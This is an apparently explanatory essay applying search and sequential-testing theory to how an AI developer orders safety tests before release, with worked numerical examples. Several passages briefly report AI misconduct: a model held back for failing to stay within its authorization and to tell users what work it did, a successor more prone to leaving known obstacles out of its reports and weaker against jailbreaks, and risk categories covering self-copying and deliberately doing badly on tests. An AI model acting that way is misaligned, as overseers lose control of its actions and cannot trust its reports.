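### Turning the cap into a price

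A manager could charge the team for each test, raising the charge until the team stayed within its budget, instead of enforcing a cap directly. The right charge is the *shadow price*, the value of one more unit of budget. This method is exact if the budget has to hold only on average, as it might for a testing department that handles many releases and can move staff between them.

Write λ for the charge per test, B for the average number of tests allowed, and V(λ) for the best average harm averted after subtracting the charges. A policy that keeps to the budget pays at most λB in charges, so the harm it averts, before any charges, cannot exceed

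V(λ) + λB

This holds for every λ, and the shadow price is the λ that gives the lowest limit. When testing is mandatory, Weitzman's rule gives V(λ) directly, with λ as the test cost.

In the running example, an average budget of two tests gives a shadow price of 0.4. The reservation values become 3.4 for A, 2.2 for B and 2 for C. The team tests A first and stops if A shows 5. Otherwise, the team tests B and stops if B shows 3. If B shows 0 and A showed 1, the team tests C. If B shows 0 and A showed 2, the fallback equals C's reservation value, so Weitzman's rule allows either testing C or stopping.

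The team would run 1.875 tests on average if it always stopped at that tie, and 2.125 if it always continued. Deciding by a fair coin toss brings the average to exactly 2. This policy averts about 3.133, which equals V(0.4) + 0.8, so no policy with the same average budget can do better. Within this range, the amount averted rises by 0.4 for each additional test per release, as the shadow price implies.

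Xie and colleagues proved that such a price exists for any average budget larger than the cost of the cheapest test, if the test results are independent and the team breaks ties in the right way. Their theorem extends a special case of a result by Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025). *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* studies firms that hire repeatedly and must meet a target on average, such as a quota for interviews. It shows that an index rule remains optimal with one such constraint, although the rule may have to switch at random between two ways of breaking ties. A limit on interviews changes the interview costs in the calculation, just as the budget changes the test costs here.

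This policy breaks a *strict* cap of two tests a quarter of the time, when it runs a third. In another quarter it stops after one. The department can lend the unused test to another release, but a team with its own fixed budget loses it. If the team follows the same rule but never runs more than two tests, it averts 3.0, compared with 3.0625 for the best policy under the cap. The rule falls short when A shows 5. It stops there because testing C would gain only 0.25 on average, less than the price of 0.4, but that gain is better than leaving the test unused.

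A price can match a strict cap when the policy it produces always uses the same number of tests. With a budget of one, any price between 1 and 2.5 leads the team to test A and then stop, which is the best mandatory policy under the cap. A price also works when the budget covers every test, because the shadow price is then zero.

The price gives a useful upper limit even when it does not give the right policy. A team that obeys a strict cap also obeys the average cap, so no mandatory policy with two tests can avert more than 3.133. The team could compare this limit with the 3.0 that a simple plan averts and decide whether to look for a better plan.

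### What a strict budget can achieve

Optional testing under a strict cap is the problem that Guha studies, in a version where one test may give only partial evidence and the team can test a category repeatedly. (With a single conclusive test per category, it is the problem in the running example.) His method uses two charges, λ for each test and η for the final choice. Each category is worth the best of three things after charges: nothing, its untested mean, or a test followed by choosing it only if the result exceeds η. For one-test categories, this is

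Gᵢ = max{0, μᵢ − η, E[max(Xᵢ − η, 0)] − λ}

With a budget of T tests, no policy can avert more than η + λT plus the sum of the Gᵢ. This limit holds for any non-negative charges η and λ. For example, with two tests, η = 2.2 and λ = 0.4, category A contributes 0.3 and the other categories contribute nothing, so the limit is 2.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.3. The best policy averts 3.1875.

Guha turns the solution into a policy by ranking categories by their value relative to the share they use of the budget and of the single final choice. The team works through the list and stops when a category meets its own rule for being chosen. If the budget runs out first, the team takes the best available option. This policy always achieves at least 43 per cent of the optimum. A second method approaches 63 per cent when the budget is large enough relative to the number of categories and the value available. A developer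 with three tests can do better by working backwards, but one with hundreds of model versions to compare could use the same upper limits to judge when further testing would add little.

Another of Guha's examples separates the effect of a small budget from the effect of poor decisions. Suppose there are 20 categories, each with a one in twenty chance of averting 1 and otherwise nothing, and the team can test 10. If all ten tests fail, it should choose an untested category. With this rule, it succeeds 43 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent under mandatory testing. A team that could test all 20 would succeed 64 per cent of the time. The first team shouldn't be blamed for this gap of 21 percentage points, because no choice of tests could have closed it.

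### When each test has its own deadline

A release date limits the total number of tests, but individual tests can have earlier deadlines. An outside laboratory may be available only this week, while the developer can run an automated test at any time before release. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* assumes that the searcher knows every deadline, opens at most one box per round, pays a known fee each time and cannot choose a box without opening it.

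The paper's rule uses each category's capped value, min(X, z). For a threshold t, the team calculates how far each category's capped value exceeds t on average, counting any shortfall as zero. It then finds the set of tests that fits the deadlines and has the largest total excess, and adjusts t until this total equals t. It runs those tests in order of their deadlines and takes the first result above t. If no result is above t, it takes the last one.

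Suppose the running example keeps its fee of 0.25 and the team has time for two tests. The rule selects A and B, whose total excess is 3.25 − 1.25t. Setting this equal to t gives a t of about 1.44. Since both tests have the same deadline, either can go first. The rule averts 2.31 after fees if the team starts with A and 2.38 if it starts with B, while the best policy averts 2.56.

The paper's rule guarantees only half of the optimum, but the previous guarantee was about a quarter. It also never returns to an earlier category, which suits a developer that must start building a safeguard as soon as it sees a result. No policy with that restriction can guarantee more than half of what a searcher who can go back could achieve.

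When all tests are free and share one deadline, the model becomes a strict cap on the number of tests, with testing mandatory. The paper shows that no order fixed in advance can guarantee more than 77.8 per cent of the optimum in this case. In its example, some boxes have a small chance of containing a modest prize and others have a far smaller chance of containing a very large one. The better policy opens the modest boxes until one succeeds, then uses all remaining openings on boxes that might hold the very large prize, as the release team does when it tests C after A shows 5. A fixed set always achieves 63 per cent, so the best possible guarantee for a plan written in advance is between 63 and 77.8 per cent.

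### Running tests in parallel

If time is the main constraint, the developer can run several tests at once, but it must then choose them before seeing any results. In the running example with two tests and no fees, the best mandatory pair is A and B, which averts 3.0, or 0.0625 less than testing one at a time. The best optional pair is B and C, with A in reserve, which averts 3.1125, a loss of 0.075. If waiting for a second round of tests would lose more than that, the developer should run the pair together.

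In *Batched Pandora's Box*, the set-up cost for each group could stand for the work of preparing a secure test environment. With such a cost, grouping neighbours in Weitzman's order can fail completely. Take a set-up cost of 10, groups of at most two, and these boxes:

| Box | Prize | Cost of opening | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 90 |
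| Expensive certainty | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| Cheap certainty | 9 | 1 | 8 |

No box is worth opening alone once the set-up cost is included. Opening either pair of neighbouring boxes loses 2 on average. Opening the first and third boxes costs 12 and yields an average best prize of 18.1, for a gain of 6.1. These two boxes share one set-up, and the cheap box's certain prize is a fallback if the long shot fails.

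A developer that fixes its groups of tests in advance, and decides only their order and when to stop, can get at least half the value of one that forms new groups after each result. Finding good groups is harder, because when the size limit can vary with the problem, even deciding whether any plan has positive value is NP-hard. No fast method can therefore guarantee a fixed fraction of the best plan's value unless P = NP.

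The paper therefore offers a weaker guarantee. For boxes that can be opened only once, its method achieves about 52 per cent of the optimum, apart from a small error, but only if its own costs are counted at 52 per cent of their true level. For boxes that give a new independent prize each time, it matches the full optimum if its costs are counted at 63 per cent. The single-opening case is closer to the release decision, because testing the same category again does not draw a new level of danger. Since both guarantees count only part of the method's costs, a developer should calculate the actual net value of a proposed schedule before adopting it.

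### Tests that may not finish in time

The models above treat a test's length as known, but expert studies can overrun. In *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies*, Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025) study jobs of uncertain length with a common deadline. A manager pays for each job before starting it and learns how long it takes only by running it. A job that misses the deadline earns nothing.

In this model, the values of completed jobs add up, whereas the release team benefits only from its best category. The model therefore fits a developer that can finish several safeguards before release better than one choosing where to direct a single programme. It also applies to a set of tests if each completed report has its own value.

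Average durations can be seriously misleading here. One of the paper's examples has two types of job, all worth 2. For one choice of parameters, each job costs 1.9 and takes a tenth of the available time on average. A job of the first type takes no time with probability 0.9 and all the available time otherwise. A job of the second type usually takes 5 per cent of the available time, but has about a 1 in 19 chance of taking all of it.

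A manager with many jobs of the first type can keep running them until one uses up the time, and earns nearly 1 on average after costs. After a single job of the second type, some time has gone, so any job that needs the whole period will miss the deadline. Every further job loses money on average, so the manager should stop, with an average gain of 0.1. A manager who knew only the average job lengths could not predict this tenfold difference.

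Such cases arise when jobs earn little compared with their cost, so that one failure cancels the gains from many successes. As that return falls, a fixed order of jobs can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best adaptive policy, even if the manager may stop early. Barak and colleagues found that if the manager may also skip jobs, a fixed order can achieve some constant fraction of the optimum, however low the returns. The manager gives each job a minimum remaining time and skips it if less is left. A developer could put the same rule in its release plan by setting a latest starting date for each expert study, based on its average length and its chance of overrunning.

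## Testing until one flaw blocks the release

A developer looking for the best use of one safeguard can stop testing once it finds a good enough category. But in a release review where any flaw blocks the release, every category has to pass.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy. But it fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, and OpenAI did not release it despite the improvement.

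In engineering, a *series system* is one that works only if all its parts work. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on how to determine, at the lowest average cost, whether such a system works. Because every test costs something, the best plan stops as soon as the answer is certain, which for a release means at the first failure or once every test has passed.

### Probability of failure per unit of cost

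Let pᵢ be the probability that category i fails its test and cᵢ the cost of that test. If the categories are independent and a test never misses a flaw or reports a false one, the team should test in descending order of pᵢ/cᵢ. Ünlüyurt credits this rule to a 1972 paper by Richard Butterworth. Weitzman's rule gives the same order if finding a flaw counts as a success and every success is worth the same.

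Take three tests, again with illustrative numbers:

| Test | Probability of failure | Cost | Probability per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated misuse suite | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Cyber exercise | 0.4 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Biology trial | 0.1 | 100 | 0.001 |

The team always pays for the suite. It reaches the cyber exercise 80 per cent of the time and the biology trial 48 per cent of the time, so the average cost is 5 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.48 × 100 = 85. The other orders cost more:

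| Order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Suite, cyber, biology (highest ratio first) | 85 |
| Cyber, suite, biology (highest probability first) | 91 |
| Cyber, biology, suite | 102.7 |
| Suite, biology, cyber | 113.8 |
| Biology, suite, cyber | 133.3 |
| Biology, cyber, suite (lowest ratio first) | 138.7 |
| All three, whatever the results | 145 |

The chance of a blocking failure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.568 in every row.

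The team does not need precise probabilities to find this order. Even if the model were certain to fail the biology trial, that trial's ratio would only rise to 0.01 and tie with the cyber exercise. The suite is so cheap that it should go first unless the model's probability of failing it is below 0.05.

### Proof by swapping two tests

The team can fix the whole order in advance. If it is still testing, every earlier test must have passed, so it has only one sequence of results to plan for. Since the categories are independent, those passes don't change the probabilities for the remaining tests.

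Now take any order and look at two tests, i and j, that come one after the other. Let Q be the probability that all earlier tests pass. The average cost of the pair is

- Q × (cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ) if i goes first,
- Q × (cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ) if j goes first.

The first cost minus the second is Q × (pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ), so testing i first is cheaper exactly when pᵢ/cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/cⱼ. The swap doesn't change the cost of the other tests, because the team runs the earlier ones before the pair and runs the later ones only if both i and j pass, which is equally likely in either order.

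Any order that breaks the rule has at least one pair of neighbouring tests with the lower ratio first, and swapping those two tests reduces the cost. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the rule's order, so no other order has a lower cost.

For example, running the cyber exercise first saves the suite's fee of 5 in 40 per cent of cases, an average saving of 2. Running the suite first saves the exercise's fee of 40 in 20 per cent of cases, an average saving of 8. The difference of 6 is the gap between the first two rows of the table.

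*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) uses the same proof for a machine that has broken down because of exactly one faulty part. It also compares the rule with the habits of two experienced motorcycle mechanics. Each mechanic gave his usual order of checks for five symptoms and estimated how long each check took and how often each part was the cause.

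For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic checked for an air leak third, although by his own estimates it caused more than half of such faults and took only 15 minutes to check. His order would take 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the ratio rule. Across all symptoms and both mechanics, the rule cut the expected time by 14 per cent. It was still faster when the estimates were off by a factor of up to about 2.5.

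Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated these times from the mechanics' estimates and did not time actual repairs. They also acknowledge that the mechanics may not have been trying to finish as fast as possible. One mechanic accepted the new order, while the other preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

### Parallel tests and required sequences

A team can save time by running tests together, but this raises the average cost. If it runs the suite and the cyber exercise at the same time, and then the biology trial if both pass, the average cost is 93 instead of 85. The extra 8 is the average amount spent on cyber exercises that a failed suite would have made unnecessary. If the team runs the suite alone and then the other two tests together, the average cost is 117.

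When each group of tests also has a set-up cost, the team must decide how to group them. Ünlüyurt reports a method for series systems that gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. This guarantee is much better than those for batched versions of Pandora's problem.

Some tests have to wait for others. A laboratory might refuse to start a trial with people until the model has passed a written test. Ünlüyurt notes that the best order can be found efficiently when each test waits for at most one other, but that the problem is NP-complete when the waiting requirements are arbitrary. A team with three or four tests can compare all the permitted orders.

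The ratio rule also assumes that a test costs the same wherever it comes in the order. Reller (1987) points out in *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems Under Imperfect Testing* that the best sequence could change noticeably if costs depended on the order. For example, if two tests share a secure environment, the second costs less when it directly follows the first.

### Why severity drops out and when it returns

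The ratio has no term for how much harm a flaw would do. Biology comes last in the example even if a biological flaw could kill thousands of people and a failure in the misuse suite would only be embarrassing. This is correct under the stated release rule because any flaw blocks the release and the team tests every category before it lets a model pass. The order of the tests therefore affects only the fees, not which models the team releases. Kalagnanam and Henrion similarly point out that if every testing strategy leads to the same diagnosis, the cost of the repair doesn't affect which test to run first.

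Severity matters again if testing can end early with a release, for example because the developer may skip tests. Suppose the AI has passed the suite and the cyber exercise, and only the biology trial remains. As with a single danger, the last test is worth its cost only if the loss it could prevent exceeds c/p, which is 1,000 for the biology trial. The threshold would be 100 if the cyber exercise came last and 25 if the suite did.

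Severity then helps determine which tests the team runs, but not their order. Once the team has chosen the tests, running them in any order blocks the same models, and the ratio rule gives the cheapest order.

The order itself depends on severity when someone else may cut testing short, for example because a competitor has launched a rival model. Suppose a released flaw would cause a loss of 10,000 in biology, 200 in cyber and 100 in general misuse. Suppose also that managers sometimes release the model straight after the first test if it passes. The table counts test costs and the average loss from released flaws, and ignores what the developer earns from a release:

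| First test | Average cost if testing runs its course | Average cost if managers cut it short |
|---|---|---|
| Suite | 85 | 869 |
| Cyber | 91 | 652 |
| Biology | 133.3 | 190 |

The suite should still go first if the chance of an interruption is below about 2.7 per cent, and the biology test should go first if it is above about 8.4 per cent. In between, the team should start with the cyber exercise, which is the test most likely to fail. A failure there blocks the release, which also keeps any undiscovered biological flaw from reaching the public.

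Stelling and colleagues warn that harm from an AI-enabled biological weapon could be irreversible or very large, which would leave developers little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. This is a strong argument against releasing a model before the biology trial, but it supports running that trial *first* only if the release might not wait for it. A developer that is certain to complete every test gains nothing by starting with biology and pays an extra 48.3 on average.

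Outsiders have reason to doubt that certainty. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Given such loose commitments, a chance of interruption above 8 per cent seems plausible, and testing for the gravest danger first is a sensible precaution. This order makes even more sense if the developer's own staff use the model during testing, because they could cause or suffer harm before testing ends.

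### The price of stopping at the first failure

A team that stops at the first failure knows it can't release the model but not what else is wrong with it. If the suite fails, there is still a 46 per cent chance that the model has a cyber flaw, a biological flaw or both. Reller describes two problems in Butterworth's paper, finding out whether a system works and finding out the state of every part. The ratio rule solves the first, but a developer that plans to repair its model also needs part of the answer to the second.

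The alternative is to continue testing after a failure. In *Sequential testing of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, Wei, Coolen and colleagues mention a "conservative" form of testing that stops only after a required number of passes or when no tests remain. When every part must work, this means running all the tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra failed in two separate areas, so OpenAI knew of more than one problem when it blocked the model.

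To compare the two approaches, suppose the developer repairs the model after each failed round and then runs all three tests on the new version. Each repair removes every flaw the team has found and adds none. The order of the tests is always suite, cyber, biology.

| Plan for each round | Average test cost until a version passes | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure | 178.5 | 0.70 |
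| Always run suite and cyber; run biology only if both pass | 182.9 | 0.62 |
| Always run all three | 227.4 | 0.57 |

The first plan has the lowest test cost but needs the most repairs, because it finds flaws one at a time. On average, the middle plan costs 4.4 more in tests and avoids 0.08 repairs, so it is better once a repair costs more than 55. Running everything is best only if a repair costs more than about 855. The middle plan is probably the most sensible for many developers. After a cheap test fails, they would run the other fairly cheap tests before repairing the model, and save the expensive trial for a version that has passed them.

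The ratio rule saves 60 over running every test, but only in a single round. A developer that abandons a model after a failure keeps all of that saving, while one that repairs the model must eventually pay for a complete set of passes, which costs 145 by itself.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the blocked model's base and train it further for later GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's pause in training overlapped with this period, so the interval does not measure how long a repair takes.

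Tests on the new version illustrate why an earlier pass cannot simply carry over. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its restrictions. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had blocked GPT-6.1, yet OpenAI released both models. Passing such a review evidently means that a model is good enough, and a developer has to decide in advance what counts as good enough.

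The conservative approach is less attractive if a repair can create new flaws, because some of what the team learns about the old version no longer applies to the new one. The team should also recalculate the ratios before each round. Suppose the old version passed the suite but failed the cyber exercise, and the developer has repaired it. If the team now estimates that the repaired model has a 0.02 probability of failing the suite, the suite's ratio drops from 0.04 to 0.004. The cyber exercise should then go first if the repaired model has more than a 16 per cent chance of failing it again.

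## Deciding on total risk after testing only some categories

A developer that weighs a model's total harm against its benefit lets a good result in one category make up for a bad result in another, which a pass-or-fail review never does. The developer may therefore be able to decide whether to release the model after testing only some of the categories.

*Attributes* (Klabjan, Olszewski and Wolinsky, 2010) studies this kind of decision. Someone is considering an object whose worth is the sum of several unknown attributes. She can pay to learn any of them, one at a time, and can accept or reject the object at any point. For a developer, accepting means releasing the model, which is worth its benefit minus the harms from all categories. Rejecting means holding it back, which is worth 0.

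A category that the developer has not tested still counts in this sum, at its average harm, because releasing the model means accepting that risk. This differs from choosing one category for a safeguard, where the categories not chosen drop out of the calculation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes dangers that OpenAI calls Research Categories, which are poorly understood or lack adequate tests. They include models that copy themselves without human help and models that deliberately do badly on tests. Any harm these abilities cause after release is part of the total, even if no one could measure it beforehand.

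### Two categories and a release in the balance

The numbers in the running example measure how much harm one safeguard would avert, so this problem needs new ones. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 30. The harm from cyber misuse is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 30, and the harm from manipulation anywhere between 6 and 18. The average harms are 18 and 12, so the expected net value of the release is 0, and before testing the developer has no reason to prefer releasing or not releasing. Each test costs 0.5 and reveals the exact harm in its category, and neither result gives information about the other.

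Compared with its average, cyber misuse can raise or lower the net value by up to 12, and manipulation by up to 6. Klabjan and colleagues work out the value of learning such evenly spread attributes. An attribute between −a and a is worth a/4 by itself. With a second attribute between −b and b, where b is smaller than a, the two together are worth

a/4 + b²/(12a)

The cyber test alone is therefore worth 3, before subtracting its cost, and the manipulation test alone is worth 1.5. Both together are worth 3.25, so the manipulation test adds only 0.25 once the developer has the cyber result. Half the time, cyber misuse moves the net value by more than 6, and no result from the manipulation test would then change the decision.

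A developer that always ran both tests would pay 0.5 for this extra 0.25. But it can wait for the cyber result before it decides on the second test. Let x be the net value that the developer expects after the cyber test, with manipulation still at its average. If x is positive, the developer will release the model unless it learns more. The manipulation test is useful only if it lowers the net value by more than x, because the developer then holds the model back and avoids a loss. The average loss avoided is

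(6 − x)²/24

This equals the test cost of 0.5 when (6 − x)² = 12, so the cutoff is x = 6 − √12, or about 2.54. The calculation for a negative x is the mirror image, with the test sometimes revealing that a model the developer would have held back is worth releasing. The developer should run the second test only if x is between −2.54 and 2.54:

| Harm found in the cyber test | Expected net value, x | Value of the manipulation test, before its cost | Best next step |
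|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | Release |
| 14 | 4 | 0.17 | Release |
| 17 | 1 | 1.04 | Test manipulation |
| 19 | −1 | 1.04 | Test manipulation |
| 22 | −4 | 0.17 | Hold back |

Such a close result occurs 21 per cent of the time. The option of running the second test adds about 0.096 on average, after its cost:

| Plan | Average net value after test costs |
|---|---|
| Release or hold back without testing | 0 |
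| Test manipulation only | 1.0 |
| Always run both tests | 2.25 |
| Test cyber misuse only | 2.5 |
| Test cyber misuse, then manipulation if it could still change the decision | 2.5 |
| Test cyber misuse, then manipulation if x is within 2.54 of zero | 2.596 |

The fifth plan stops testing only when the decision is certain to be right. It runs the second test half the time, and those extra tests cancel the plan's entire gain over testing cyber misuse alone.

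Gkenosis, Grammel and colleagues (2018), in *The Stochastic Score Classification Problem*, study this stricter kind of testing. A doctor counts a patient's positive test results to assign a low, medium or high risk class, and stops only when the remaining tests can't change the class. A release that any single flaw would block is the special case in which one positive result determines the class. For the general problem, *Non-Adaptive Stochastic Score Classification and Explainable Halfspace Evaluation* (2021) gave the first method that keeps the average cost within a fixed multiple of the minimum. A rule based on certainty is easier to defend to outsiders, but it ignores how unlikely a mistake may already be and how little harm it would do.

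If the benefit of the release were 40 instead of 30, the net value would average 10, and the developer should release the model without testing. There would still be a one in nine chance that the harms exceeded the benefit, but even perfect knowledge of both harms would be worth only about 0.30, less than the cost of one test.

### When the order is known

Klabjan and colleagues prove that a simple index determines the best order in one case. There must be two independent attributes, each distributed symmetrically around its mean, and the object must be worth exactly as much on average as rejecting it. For each attribute X, measured from its mean, the index is the cutoff x* that solves

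x* = −c + E[max(0, x* + X)]

The left side is the value of accepting the object at once when its expected value is x*, and the right side is the value of learning the attribute first. With an even spread between −w and w, the cutoff x* is w − 2√(wc), which gives 7.10 for cyber misuse and 2.54 for manipulation. The developer should test the category with the higher cutoff first, then use the other category's cutoff to decide whether to continue.

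Testing manipulation first would waste money here. The result can move the net value by at most 6, which is within the cyber cutoff of 7.10, so the developer would always have to run the cyber test too. This order would average 2.25, against 2.596 for the best plan. Testing cyber misuse first is better unless that test costs more than about 1.87, nearly four times the cost of the manipulation test.

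The proof compares the best plan that starts with the lower-cutoff attribute to a deliberately imperfect plan that starts with the other attribute. After the first test, the imperfect plan uses the higher cutoff instead of the correct lower one, so it runs the second test too often. Klabjan and colleagues show that it still does at least as well as the first plan. In the example, it yields 2.45, compared with 2.25 for the first plan.

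The theorem applies only when the decision starts exactly balanced between release and no release, a condition few real releases would meet. The draft's only comment on asymmetric attributes is that the solution is much less elegant. The published version, *Attributes* (2014), promises a solution only in some special cases. *Search with Multiple Attributes* (Sanjurjo, 2017) reports that the complete policy was known only when there are two unknown attributes and the object is worth the same on average as the alternative.

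Sanjurjo extends the result about order. If all tests cost the same and the attributes are symmetric and can be ranked by how widely they are spread, the most variable attribute should always come first, regardless of the number of attributes or the object's starting value. A developer with equally expensive tests could therefore fix the order in advance, but would still have to calculate when to stop.

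*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2019) reports a similar pattern when information about each attribute accumulates gradually. Under certain conditions on the prior, it is best to begin with the single most informative source and add others at fixed times, whatever the results so far. The schedule can be fixed because the decision depends on one number, the total, and a choice among three or more separate options can't be simplified in this way.

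For other cases, the developer can work backwards. With y as the net value expected so far and S as the set of untested categories,

V(S, y) = max{ 0, y, max over i in S of ( −cᵢ + E[V(S without i, y + Xᵢ)] ) }

The three terms are the values of holding the model back, releasing it now, and running the best available test. Each result is added to y, whereas only the best result counted in the search for one category. Ten categories with three possible results each give about a million situations, which a computer can still evaluate quickly.

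### Why the best single test can mislead

A developer that must choose all its tests in advance might build the list greedily, starting with the test that has the highest value after subtracting its cost, then adding whichever test helps most until no single addition is worthwhile. Klabjan and colleagues show that this can fail. Suppose one major category moves the net value up or down by 12 with equal probability, and its test costs 1.25. Three minor categories each move it up or down by 10, and their tests cost 0.5 each.

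Alone, the major test is worth 4.75 and a minor test 4.5, so the greedy method picks the major one. It then stops, because no minor result can outweigh a change of 12. But the best list contains only the three minor tests, which together are worth 7.5 before costs and 6 after them.

So the value of further tests does not always fall. After the major test, one minor test adds nothing, but two add 2 before costs, because they can reverse the decision only together. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that it may take several observations to justify a change of action. The usual guarantee that a greedy choice achieves about 63 per cent of the optimum therefore does not apply.

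Testing one category at a time does not remove the problem. Suppose the developer has run the major test and expects a net value of 12 from release. No single further test could change the decision to release, so a developer that looks only one step ahead will release the model. A developer that plans further ahead will test the minor categories, because it can then expect a net value of 13.375 after testing costs. One bad result would reduce the expected net value to 2, and a second might show that the release would do more harm than good. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) warns of the same premature stopping in programs that pay for data before they classify a case.

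Greedy selection can also favour expensive tests too much. Suppose the cyber test from the first example costs 1.75, while manipulation and another category with the same spread cost 0.25 each to test. Any one of the three tests has a net value of 1.25. The two cheap tests together have a net value of 1.5, but adding one or both of them to the cyber test leaves the net value at 1.25. Klabjan and colleagues conclude more generally that someone consulting several sources should lean towards cheaper, less informative ones than someone consulting only one.

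Even calculating the value of one list can be difficult. Klabjan and colleagues prove that no fast method can always find the best list unless P = NP, even when each attribute has only two equally likely values. The proof again uses the Partition problem. If the values are whole numbers of moderate size, each list's value is easy to compute, but there may still be too many lists to evaluate. They leave open whether the developer could find the best list by evaluating a manageable number of them, and whether a fast method could at least guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value.

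A general index rule for the sequential problem also seems unlikely. *A More General Pandora Rule?* by Olszewski and Weber studies searchers who benefit from every prize they find, not only the best one. It shows that recalculating each box's reservation value after every discovery gives a rule that is optimal for all costs and prize distributions only if the problem is equivalent to one of Weitzman's. The theorem does not cover problems where unopened boxes also affect the payoff, as untested categories do here, so it does not strictly rule out an index for release decisions.

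### Objections to adding harms

Many safety rules set a separate limit for each category, and neither a large benefit nor a low risk in another category can make up for exceeding one. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold in a category until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, also organises its assessment by category.

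Such a limit changes which tests are worth running. Suppose a rule in the first example forbids release if the harm from manipulation exceeds 16, and requires the developer to test for this before any release. The developer should still start with cyber misuse, because a bad enough result makes the second test unnecessary. But it can no longer release the model straight after a good cyber result, so it tests manipulation 61 per cent of the time instead of 21 per cent, and its average net value falls from 2.596 to 2.25. This fall is a real loss only if the common scale is right, and people who want separate limits often reject that scale. They may believe, for example, that more useful software cannot compensate the victims of a weapon.

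A model can meet the limit for every risk category and still have too high a total risk, but a developer can use category limits together with a limit on the total. According to *AI Act Documents*, signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice commit to specifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk and using them to decide whether to proceed. Those criteria could include both kinds of limit. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews the remaining risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Such a group could consider the total after each category has met its own limit.

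Catastrophic harms make the sum much less reliable. No harm in the examples above exceeds 30, but suppose biological misuse has a small probability p of causing a harm of 10,000 and otherwise causes none. If p is 1 in 1,000, this adds 10 to the average harm. A perfect test for this misuse would be worth about 10 to a developer otherwise ready to release, far more than the 0.5 it costs. Adding harms therefore does not necessarily lead a developer to neglect a catastrophe.

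But if the developer thinks p is 1 in 100,000, the danger adds only 0.1 to the average and the test is no longer worth running. The break-even point is about 1 in 20,000. Hardly anyone could estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that point. Even people who trusted the estimate might not want to judge an irreversible disaster by its average. For such dangers, it is safer to set a separate limit and require evidence before the developer can assume the limit is met. The sum is better suited to trade-offs among moderate harms that people can repair or compensate for.

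The weights in the sum can also cause problems when one group runs the tests and another decides on the release. Bardhi's *Attributes* (2024) analyses an agent who chooses which attributes of a project to examine in order to influence someone else's decision, when the two disagree about how much each attribute matters. In Benkert, Matyskova and Starkov's *Strategic Attribute Learning*, a researcher who expects the decision-maker to overreact to new information chooses to learn nothing. An evaluation team that expected managers to cancel a release over a minor finding would have the same reason not to test. The team has less influence over the decision if the managers choose the tests themselves, or fix the list before anyone knows which results would be inconvenient.

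## Tests that give evidence and not certainty

The calculations so far assume that a test is always right about its category. Real tests can miss a danger, because testers may never try the request that triggers it. They can also raise a false alarm, for example when a grading program marks a harmless answer as dangerous. The team therefore has to decide both which test to run and how many times to repeat it, and when it stops testing, it can still only estimate the probability that the AI is safe.

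### A flaw that a test can miss

Suppose exactly one category hides a flaw, and category i is the one with probability pᵢ. Each run of its test costs cᵢ and, if the flaw is there, finds it with probability dᵢ, whatever happened in earlier runs. The test never reports a flaw that does not exist. If nᵢ runs have come back clean, the team should next run the test with the highest value of

pᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^nᵢ × dᵢ / cᵢ

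The numerator is the probability, judged before any testing, that category i contains the flaw, the first nᵢ runs miss it, and the next run finds it. For a test that never misses, the formula reduces to pᵢ/cᵢ, the ratio rule for release reviews.

Take two categories whose tests cost 1 each:

| Clean runs so far | First category (p = 0.6, d = 0.5) | Second category (p = 0.4, d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
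| 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.00036 |
| 4 | 0.01875 | 0.000036 |

The team tests the second category once, then the first category four times, then the second again. The second test rarely misses, so one clean run cuts the probability that the flaw is in that category from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. The first test is so weak that it takes four clean runs before the two categories are roughly equally likely to contain the flaw. This order finds the flaw after 2.46 tests on average. Strict alternation takes 2.69 if the team starts with the first category and 2.89 if it starts with the second.

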